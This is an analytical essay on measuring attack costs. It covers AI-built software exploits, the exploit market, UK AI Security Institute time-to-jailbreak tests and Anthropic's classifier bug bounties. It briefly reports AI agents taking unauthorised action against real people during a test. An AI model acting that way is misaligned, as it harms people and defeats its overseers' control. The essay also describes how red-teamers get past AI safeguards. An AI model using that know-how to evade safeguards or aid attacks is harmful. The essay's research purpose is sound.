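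The delays had different causes. Nobody published technical details of the WooCommerce flaw for more than three months, and attacks began within days of reliable exploit code becoming available. Researchers published sample code for the Fortinet flaw within two days of disclosure, but attackers took months to use it. The time from the first public code to the first attack distinguishes the flaw that was easy to exploit from the one that was hard, but it also depends on how much attackers want to get in. Mandiant has found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and its use in attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

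To measure how hard a flaw is to exploit, analysts would need to know when attackers began work and how many hours they spent. An attacker who starts on the day of the patch and finishes in ten days has the same time-to-exploit as one who ignores the flaw for nine days and then exploits it in an afternoon.

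## When AI makes exploits cheaper to build

Better tools let attackers do the same work in less time, so even a complete record of their hours would not measure the strength of the software alone. In 2026, several teams measured what an exploit costs when an AI model does most of the work. Some gave successive models the same flaws, so differences in the target cannot explain why the later models did better.

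### The labour in an exploit before AI

The best baseline for exploit development time comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, shared by a private group of exploit developers. For 159 of these, the group's records show how long it took to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The median was 22 days. About 31% took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

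These are calendar days, which can include months when nobody was working on the exploit. A developer might try for a few weeks, put the flaw aside, and come back to it when a customer asked. RAND's count also starts only once somebody has found the flaw, so it leaves out the search. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that the search usually took between two weeks and three months, with an average of about a month.

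A month of searching and 22 days of development come to about 37 working days. Ablon and Bogart assumed a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for overheads, or about $805 per working day. At that rate, the labour for one exploit costs roughly $29,900, excluding equipment and failed projects. If half of all projects fail after the same amount of work, the expected cost of a success is about $60,000.

DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated in 2025 that an exploit against a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work, much longer than RAND found. The difference may mean that software became harder to exploit after RAND's data ended, but RAND's sample also includes easier targets, and buyers may now demand more reliable exploits.

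### The same flaws, newer models

In March 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. The company concluded that finding a flaw was an order of magnitude cheaper than exploiting one.

A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the same test on the same version of Firefox with a newer Anthropic model, which succeeded 181 times. The paper does not give the cost. Even if the test cost ten times as much as the first, each success would have cost only about $220. Both tests used a stripped-down Firefox without its sandbox, so neither figure is the price of an attack on someone using the real browser.

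Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave six Anthropic models the same 18 Firefox patches and asked them to use each patch to build an exploit for the flaw it fixed. Every model had three tries per patch and the same limit on how much text it could process. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. The other two models exploited none.

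The same team then tested the models on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit, and the total seems to include the 13 patches on which it failed. None of the other models built one. A tester with only Opus 4.8 would have reported that these flaws were too hard to exploit within the budget, although Mythos Preview exploited eight of them that same month.

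Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the cost of finding one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. An early attempt took 25 hours and $350 and failed. By July 2026 a model could find the flaw for $43, and by September for $4.24, in 13 minutes. The flaw did not change, so the entire fall came from the attacker's side. Xint sells automated security testing and picked just one flaw, so a tenfold fall in two months may not be typical. The figures also cover only finding the flaw.

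### What the cost figures leave out

The lowest cost figures usually describe a success picked out afterwards. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues say that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Their thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total. That total overstates the cost of finding a flaw in OpenBSD, since the runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings, the average would be about $500.

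Carlini and colleagues also describe two exploits for known Linux flaws that cost under $1,000 and under $2,000 to build. The model had chosen 40 flaws to attempt from a list of 100, and more than half of the attempts worked. But several thousand scans of the Linux kernel for new flaws produced no exploit that worked from another computer. The two prices don't measure the cost of that harder kind of attack.

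Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a system that researchers from the security firms TrendAI and CHT Security built in three days. In 72 hours, the system found more than 300 critical zero-days in plugins for WordPress, the software behind several hundred million websites. Each zero-day cost about $20 in AI usage to find.

The researchers confirmed every flaw by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each. At $150 an hour, that adds $75–150, so a confirmed zero-day cost $95–170. The security company Wordfence (2025), which runs a bounty programme for WordPress flaws, was paying an average of $175.55 per valid report in November 2025, so someone doing this for the bounties would have made little profit. A criminal could skip the manual checking and try each attack on a real site, so the cost without it may be closer to what an attacker pays.

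Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that $20 would not buy a way into any given WordPress site, because the quality of plugin code varies. Exploits for even easier targets cost far less. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a cost of five to eight cents per working exploit for add-on packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers.

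The second WordPress price was for an attack on the core software, which has far fewer flaws than the plugins. Adam Kues found such an attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for about $25, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). The model used half a week's allowance on a $200 subscription, and $25 is that share of the fee. OpenAI's computing may have cost more. Kues also spent the next day working out what the model had done, which would add about $1,200 at $150 an hour. One success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, so the expected cost could be much higher.

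The newest studies are more useful because they include the cost of failed attempts. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) tested AI systems on 869 cases from the ExploitGym benchmark. Its system with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, cost $20.91 per case and exploited 157 of the flaws, or about $116 per success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $35.43 per case and exploited 129, or about $239 per success. An older model, GLM-5.2, was cheaper than either at about $53 per success, so the newest model isn't always the cheapest for an attacker.

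OpenAI's own run in November 2026 was much larger. Its system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them in 30 hours, for $1.2 million, according to *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026). That is about $1,270 per exploit. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the model, which OpenAI had not yet released, also wrote a patch for each flaw, so part of the money paid for defence.

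| 2026 | Target | Model | Spending | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Known flaws in Firefox, no sandbox | Opus 4.6 | $4,000 | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | Finding the flaws, escaping the sandbox |
| April | OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings in 1,000 runs | Building exploits, human checking |
| May | WordPress plugins | Not named | $20 per flaw | More than 300 flaws | 30–60 minutes of checking per flaw, building the system |
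| June | 21 Windows kernel patches | Mythos Preview | $15,700 | 8 exploits | Choosing victims, delivering the attack, avoiding detection |
| July | WordPress core | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | $25 | 1 exploit | A day of human work, the chance of failure |
| November | 869 ExploitGym cases | GLM-5.3 | $20.91 per case | 157 exploits | Building the system |
| November | 1,724 Linux flaws | Unreleased OpenAI model | $1.2 million | 948 exploits | Delivering the attack, building the system |

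Success rates also depend on whether the attacker has the source code. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), AI agents were given only compiled programs. They identified the flaw in most tasks, but OpenAI's Codex exploited only 20% of them, Claude 6% and Kimi, a Chinese model, none. Software whose source code is private may therefore still cost more to attack than these Linux and WordPress figures suggest.

RAND's $29,900 is about 15 times the $2,000 that Mythos Preview needed for a Windows exploit, but the two figures cover different work, so the ratio doesn't measure how much cheaper AI has made exploits. RAND's developers had to find their own flaws and make the exploits good enough to sell. Mythos Preview started from a patch that showed where the flaw was, and its exploit only had to work on a test machine.

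### Will cheaper discovery bring prices down?

Exploit sellers disagree with some makers of AI tools about how AI affects the exploit market. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that finding valuable flaws is not becoming a commodity. He notes that brokers' top offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million, even though automated tools for finding flaws kept improving. If those tools had made valuable flaws plentiful, he reasons, offers would have fallen.

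Vlcek thinks AI has split the market. A flaw that a public model finds in response to a simple request is worth almost nothing, because the vendor and every other attacker can find it the same way. Buyers pay for flaws that only one party can find. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI tools that it says find such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

The prices don't prove his point. They are offers, and Crowdfense was already offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024, so most of the rise can't be a response to models released in 2026.

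Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, argues in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that AI shortens an exploit's useful life. She calls an exploit a "half-day" if the vendor doesn't yet know about the flaw but AI models are searching the same code so heavily that somebody will probably find it soon. For a short time it is worth as much as any other zero-day. But buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, and they now also risk buying one that a rival already has or that the vendor is about to patch.

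Both authors think an exploit is valuable because it is exclusive. They differ mainly on how often separate searchers find the same flaw. In their 2002–2016 data, Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. They estimated that an exploit stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, that average would drop to about eight months.

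Neither Vlcek nor d'Antoine gives an updated rate. Vlcek says that different AI tools searching the same code find sets of flaws that barely overlap. D'Antoine expects more overlap in popular products, because AI companies have hired many of the best researchers and will train their models on the targets those people know. More people are searching with AI, though that doesn't show whether they find the same flaws. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of bug reports made with AI's help rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring, based on researchers' own reports of their AI use.

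When an exploit works for less time, its price can fall while the price per month of access rises. Suppose access to a phone is worth $250,000 a month to a government, and an exploit chain costs $1.2 million to build. If the chain lasts 24 months, the government would pay up to $6 million. If the buyer and seller settle halfway between that and the cost of building it, the price is $3.6 million, or $150,000 per month.

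If faster rediscovery cuts the chain's life to six months, the government would pay at most $1.5 million. The seller still needs $1.2 million, so the price is $1.35 million. The chain now costs 63% less, but access costs $225,000 a month, 50% more than before. Two years of access takes four chains, which cost $5.4 million in total. If the life drops to four months, the chain is worth only $1 million to the government, less than it costs to build, so there is no sale.

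AI may also lower the building cost. With *C* for the building cost, *L* for the life in months and *v* for the value of a month's access, the price per month in this example is

*v*/2 + *C*/(2*L*).

If an exploit chain's life and the cost of building it both fall to a quarter, with the cost going from $1.2 million to $300,000, each chain sells for $900,000 and a month's access costs $150,000 again. The monthly price rises only if an exploit's life shrinks faster than the cost of building it. Brokers' offers could therefore fall because exploits have become cheaper to build, because they no longer last as long, or both, but only a lower building cost would mean that software has become cheaper to break.

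### After the flaws are fixed

Defenders use the same models, and the flaws they fix are no longer available to attackers on updated machines. Opus 4.6 reported 112 bugs in Firefox, and all of them were real, according to Carlini and colleagues. Mozilla patched the bugs used in the exploit test in the next version of Firefox. InfoQ (2026) reports that two Mozilla engineers compared the moment to the early days of fuzzing, which feeds a program vast amounts of random input until it crashes. They thought widely used software probably had a large backlog of bugs that people could now discover.

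If such a backlog exists, attack costs measured in spring 2026 may be unusually low. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that vendors had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found. Searching the same programs a year later might cost much more if vendors have cleared the backlog by then.

Suppose a model finds 40 flaws in a program for $20,000, or $500 each. The developers fix all 40, and a second $20,000 search with the same model finds only ten more, at $2,000 each. The fixes have made flaws four times as expensive to find with that model. Then a newer model finds flaws in the fixed program for $400 each. The cost has fallen below the original $500 because the newer model is better at finding flaws, but anyone who looked only at the published figures would conclude that the program had become weaker.

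To separate the two effects, testers also need to run the old model on the new version. Both Xiao and colleagues and Xint kept the target fixed and changed the model, which is the right way to measure progress in AI, but a vendor measuring the effect of its fixes has to keep the model fixed.

How long the benefit lasts depends on how many flaws are left. Anthropic spent about $10,000 searching FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and by April developers had fixed three of the flaws it found. In August AISLE announced 21 more security issues in FFmpeg, and later that month it reported six serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 19 years. Anthropic may already have known about some of these, since some of its reports were not yet public, but the code still had flaws after one expensive search by a strong model. Google has fixed the three bugs in XBOW's six-day attack on Chrome,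 according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The next attack will cost more only if equally useful bugs have become rarer.

A fix can lower the cost of attacking people who haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. Xiao and colleagues found that Mozilla's fixes were public for a median of 19 days before they reached users in a new version of Firefox. Mythos Preview built its first exploit from one of these fixes in less than an hour. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that even a company using Microsoft's automatic update service for Windows takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of its machines, and can wait until day 11 to force a restart.

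Within days, the $25 attack on WordPress no longer worked on updated sites and was free to use on the rest. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) explains that WordPress released a fix on July 17, 2026, and forced automatic updates. Other researchers soon published working code, and security firms saw attempts to use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*.

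### Whose tools, and when

Schechter defined the cost to break as the lowest cost at which anyone could break a system, so by his definition it fell as soon as Anthropic had a working Mythos Preview. But Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners, so most criminals still faced the old costs. Their costs fall when they get a comparable tool, which is hard to prevent because nobody can withdraw open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 once people have downloaded them.

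Attackers have begun to catch up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found in September that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. In November, Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported that criminals and government-backed groups were using systems of several AI agents in real attacks.

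Any published cost of an attack therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker's tools. "A Windows exploit costs $2,000" is close to meaningless without them. That figure is a rounded average from June 2026, when running Mythos Preview on 21 recent patches cost $15,700 and produced exploits for eight of them. Each exploit worked only for someone who could already run programs on the machine. The description should also say whether the model's safeguards were on. Xiao and colleagues turned them off for Anthropic's public models, whereas an ordinary customer seeking the same help would first have had to get past them.

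## The UK AI Security Institute's time to find a jailbreak

Someone who asks a public AI model for help with an attack usually has to get past its safeguards, the measures its developer uses to stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Some also ban accounts that keep making such requests, or add classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan conversations and block dangerous text. A jailbreak is a way past these safeguards.

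Many jailbreaks produce only a single bad answer, but a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compares it to a recipe. Universality matters most for projects that take many exchanges with the model, such as developing a biological weapon, because the attacker would otherwise need a new trick for every question.

Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. Red-teamers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. His team measures safeguards by time-to-jailbreak, the expert working time needed to find a jailbreak that meets a stated standard. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues had called for this kind of experiment, which records the effort of "tame" attackers.

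### From 10 minutes to seven hours

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and over seven hours on the second. The institute rounds this to a 40-fold increase. It expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one.

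The institute has published only part of the design.

| Part of the design | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two leading systems from 2024–25 | Their names, and whether the same developer made both |
| Attackers | Expert red-teamers | How many, and whether the same people tested both models |
| Access | The institute works in partnership with developers | Whether testers saw more than an ordinary user would, or risked a ban |
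| Success | A high rate of compliance with harmful biology requests | The rate, and the number of requests |
| Attempts | One time per model | Any failed searches, and how much times vary |
| Carry-over | A publicly known attack on the first model, a new one on the second | Which tools and techniques the team brought to the second test |

The comparison is between two jailbreaks that worked about equally well, as measured by compliance. But compliance is a fairly weak standard, and AISI warns that it doesn't show whether the model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. AISI also says that its universal jailbreaks in general extract information nearly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. Accuracy is a stricter test, because a jailbreak can get a model to answer but impair it so much that it answers incorrectly.

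"Universal" can also mean different things. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as working across a range of harmful request categories, but the two timed jailbreaks only had to work on biology requests.

Even the hours are ambiguous, because seven hours of expert effort could be one person working for seven hours or two people working for three and a half. McQueen and colleagues had the same problem with the Chalmers students. Expert hours also exclude the computing time of any automated tools.

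The biggest difference between the two tests is the work they measured. The attack on the first model was already public, and Davies says his team knew about it. The 10 minutes therefore covers finding and applying a known attack, while the seven hours includes inventing a new one. This is like comparing the time needed to use a published exploit on an unpatched computer with the time needed to develop a new zero-day. If the institute had also needed to discover the first attack, and that had taken three hours, the first model would have taken 190 minutes and the increase would have been just over twofold.

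Ten minutes is still a fair estimate of how long an expert needed to break the first model, since criminals could use the public attack too. Blocking known attacks is also an improvement, because it stops people who can only copy them. But the 40-fold figure combines this improvement with any increase in the difficulty of finding new attacks, and a single pair of times is not enough to separate the two.

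### Why some requests are better protected

The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. The time it needed varied widely, even among recent models.

Davies reports that, on one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He also says that one developer's latest model might take 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's five hours. AISI specifies that this second comparison was also for biological misuse. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories where they had some protection.

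Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest to protect. Users can cheaply train away a model's refusals and run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't patch copies that people already have. Attacks on these models took about as little time as attacks on the less well-defended closed models. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

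Davies attributes the improvements mainly to targeted investment by companies, such as building classifiers and training models specifically to resist attacks. When he started, some people expected that smarter models would simply understand when to refuse. The best evidence against this is that, within one model, one kind of request took 30 times as long to jailbreak as another. The model's general ability is the same for both kinds of request, so it can't explain the difference.

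Some of that gap may come from the subject, though. AISI points out that misuse is easier to block without hurting honest users when few harmless requests resemble it. A developer might spend the same amount on safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and still get better results in biology, because security professionals have legitimate reasons to ask many of the same questions as criminals.

The institute's other evidence comes from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. More capable models resisted the attacks slightly better on average, but a model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This supports Davies's view, but the competition measured how often attacks succeeded, not how long attackers took to find one that worked. The institute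 also gives no figures for what companies spent on safeguards, so it can't show how much protection a given investment provides.

Because jailbreak times vary between developers, the result depends heavily on which models are compared. If the 30-minute model came out after the seven-hour one, a report comparing those two would have shown a 14-fold decline. The institute says it doesn't intend its report to compare specific models or developers, but the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". That wording suggests an older model and its successor, though the two may have come from different developers.

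### Results in 2026

The later results come mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including those where the model carries out a task over many steps.

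OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave the institute prevented the testers from checking whether the final safeguards worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier set of safeguards than the final one.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, also says that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is probably the same test, so it shouldn't count as a second result.

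In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described several rounds of testing by the institute, which found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

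The testers of GPT-5.6 had "grey box" access, meaning they could see parts of the system that OpenAI hides from users. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message.

| Published | Model | Type of misuse | Expert time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First of two leading models | Biological | 10 minutes | Not disclosed |
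| December 2025 | Second, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Not disclosed |
| December 2025 | One model, two kinds of request | Biological; other | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes | Not disclosed |
| December 2025 | Recent models from two developers | Biological | About 30 minutes; about 5 hours | Not disclosed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Not disclosed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often "within hours" | Grey box |

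The published times don't show whether the trend has continued. Another 40-fold increase would have raised the time from seven hours to 280, and no published result is close to that. But both OpenAI results are for cyber misuse, where protection in 2025 may have been much weaker than in biology. The six hours on GPT-5.5 is slightly less than the seven hours for biology, but it would be a 36-fold increase over the roughly 10 minutes that "other" requests took, if those included cyber ones.

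The two OpenAI results are also hard to compare. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, yet the institute still found a jailbreak within hours. The institute's extra access may explain this. If seeing the classifiers' labels cuts the search time to a third, a jailbreak that takes a grey-box tester six hours would take an outsider 18. The safeguards could then have become three times as hard to defeat without any change in the reported time.

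Two other 2026 system cards don't extend the series. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the institute tested the model's cyber abilities and alignment, while private firms did the external testing of its safeguards. The jailbreak testing section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers work by OpenAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and four private firms, but none by the institute.

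The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents took unauthorised action against real people during a test, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The evaluations were on hold when Astra came out in September. By October 1, the institute was able to resume most of its evaluations. The pause may have prevented it from testing Astra's safeguards, or the timing may be a coincidence.

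### How uncertain the 40-fold figure is

The time a single search takes depends heavily on luck, because the tester may try the right idea first or last. Littlewood and colleagues' exponential model, which assumes a constant chance of success per hour, gives a rough idea of how much luck matters.

Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak, and a tester searches each once. The chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 42, that is 1 in 43, or about 2%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result.

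However, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. In the same model, the ratio of two single search times falls within a factor of 19 of the true ratio 90% of the time, so an observed ratio of 42 is compatible with a true improvement from about twofold (42/19) to about 800-fold (42 × 19). Real searches may vary less, especially when a known attack either works at once or fails. Repeating the searches would measure this variation, but a tester who has found one jailbreak can't start again without knowing it.

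The 2% figure also applies only if the institute chose the two models before it knew the times. If testers search ten equally well-protected models once each, there is about an even chance that the longest search takes at least 40 times as long as the shortest. The institute hasn't explained how it chose the pair. It may have picked the clearest example of progress, which would be reasonable for a report on trends but would exaggerate the typical improvement.

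Testers also learn between tests. Davies says that each time defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. The 40-fold figure therefore probably understates how much harder the models became to jailbreak. If six months of practice had halved the time the team needed for any model, then without that practice the team would have needed 14 hours for the second model, an 84-fold increase.

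Working with the developers may have the opposite effect. The institute reports the jailbreaks it finds, and companies fix them. Later models may therefore resist the institute's favourite techniques better than techniques its testers have never tried. A different team of equal skill might have broken the second model in two hours. OpenAI says its private testers also build up knowledge over successive launches, so this problem isn't unique to the institute.

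Automation makes expert hours even harder to compare over time. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star describes the red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a request. Suppose a tool takes 400 hours to build and then breaks each of ten models with two hours of an expert's attention. Each model took two hours to break if only the expert's attention is counted, but 42 hours if the building time is split among the ten. A reader who doesn't know how the institute counts such work can't tell whether a drop from seven hours to two means weaker safeguards or better tools.

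### What a stable team can show

Despite these problems, the institute's approach keeps more things constant than any of the software measures. Broker offers change with the number of buyers and their budgets, and the line-up at Pwn2Own changes with the prizes, the rules and Chinese policy. The institute has tested successive models for two years with the same basic aim. Its testers attack models as their job, so their effort doesn't depend on whether somebody else offers a higher price.

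The institute has broken every system it has tested. If every search ends in a jailbreak, the institute has a time for each one, which also avoids Pwn2Own's problem of unrecorded failures. The institute could publish all of these times instead of a few examples, and a series of 20 or 30 would be much better evidence than one pair.

This advantage will disappear if safeguards become so strong that the testers can't break them. Suppose the team breaks four models in 5, 8, 10 and 12 hours and gives up on a fifth after 200. The successful searches average under nine hours, but the fifth model withstood more than 20 times that much work. Unless the institute also published the 200 hours as a lower bound, its figures would leave out the biggest improvement.

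Even an accurate series would measure only an expert's cost for one route. At $150 an hour, the institute's two jailbreaks cost about $25 and $1,050 in labour. Even the second figure is small for someone who has the skill and can reuse the jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Safeguards may hold back novices for much longer, but the institute hasn't measured how long. Novices can also copy a jailbreak that someone else has published.

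Attackers can also pick a different model. If one developer's model takes seven hours to jailbreak and a similarly capable rival model takes 30 minutes, an attacker who knows this will use the rival. Open-weight models were only four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025, according to external data cited by AISI. Strong safeguards on the best closed models can therefore delay access to a dangerous ability, but probably not for long once an open-weight model has it too. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare.

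## Red-team hours and jailbreak bounties at AI developers

The UK institute relies on a small team of professionals. Anthropic has also had large groups of outsiders attack its safeguards, paying those who succeed and counting the total hours spent. In its best-known test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking one system without finding a universal jailbreak.

That system used constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. An AI model generates examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. The classifiers scan users' messages and Claude's answers, and they can cut off an answer partway through.

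### Three tests of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of those invited, 183 took an active part. An answer counted if it contained at least half as many of the key details as an unguarded model's answer. None of the participants' 113 reports described a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeded on all ten questions. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and $95,000 in total.

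The 3,000-hour figure is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from logs of when each person sent messages, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

This prototype would have been unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

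Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of a public challenge held that February, in which participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four, a team of two people, used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's jailbreak to be borderline universal.

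Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so two of the five days that the system resisted had no prize money on offer. It offered $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners. The participant count also seems to omit anyone who tried the first question and failed, because Anthropic's chart shows exactly that many people, 339, passing it.

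The third test covered a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 using much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. Participants found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight.

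The new system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 44%, but the number of red-teaming hours doesn't reflect this improvement. A developer can make any model take longer to jailbreak by having it refuse more harmless requests, so the number of hours means little without the refusal rate.

### What no success in 3,000 hours proves

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, as in Littlewood and colleagues' exponential model. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3. If nobody succeeds in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/3,000, or one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. With the best estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound is about one per 1,600 hours.

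The first test can't rule out a true rate of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Five people working full time put in that many hours in five weeks. At that rate, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one jailbreak.

The first two tests also don't show that the prototype was stronger than the system in the public challenge. A system that yields an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours has a 44% chance of getting through 3,000 hours without one. The bound from the 2026 system's record, about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, is even looser than the prototype's only because people spent less time attacking the 2026 system.

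The calculation assumes that every hour of work is equally productive, which is probably wrong. The 183 participants averaged about 16 hours each if the total was 3,000 hours, or 26 hours each under the best estimate. Participants counted as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so some may have spent only an evening on it. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of preparation, a single attacker working full time will find it in two and a half weeks, but 183 people who each stop after 16 hours will never find it. The Chalmers students seldom breached anything while they were still learning the system, and each of the 183 participants had to go through that phase separately.

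The bound also depends on the testers' skill. Most of the people Anthropic invited had some experience of jailbreaking, but suppose only ten of the 183 were as good as the UK institute's testers. At 16 hours each, those ten worked for 160 hours, so the upper bound on the jailbreak rate for people with their skill is 3/160, or one jailbreak per 53 hours. The other 2,840 hours are weak evidence about what an expert could do.

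The results also depend on what counts as success. In the first test, nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions at half detail. If those had counted, the test would have produced one success per 330 hours instead of none. In the public challenge, the rate is one success per 3,700 hours if only the clear universal jailbreak counts, but one per 925 hours if all four winners do.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a jailbreak for some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the strict standard by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs correct help with nearly all of them. Based on their most successful participant, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step.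 The chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step project would then be about 0.6%.

That is a good reason to treat a universal jailbreak as much worse than a partial one. But Sharma and colleagues present their model only as an illustration, and an attacker who gets seven answers can look for the other three elsewhere. A standard of half the detail can also overstate an attacker's success. The researchers read the highest-scoring answers and found that many earned points for key words but would have been of little practical use.

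Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that worked against the older classifiers and found that Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Two jailbreaks that each took 27 hours to find may therefore differ greatly in their value to an attacker.

### Did the classifiers get stronger?

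Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the classifiers, all tested by bounty hunters. Because some versions were tested more than others, they divided the number of high-risk jailbreaks for each version by the number of attempts.

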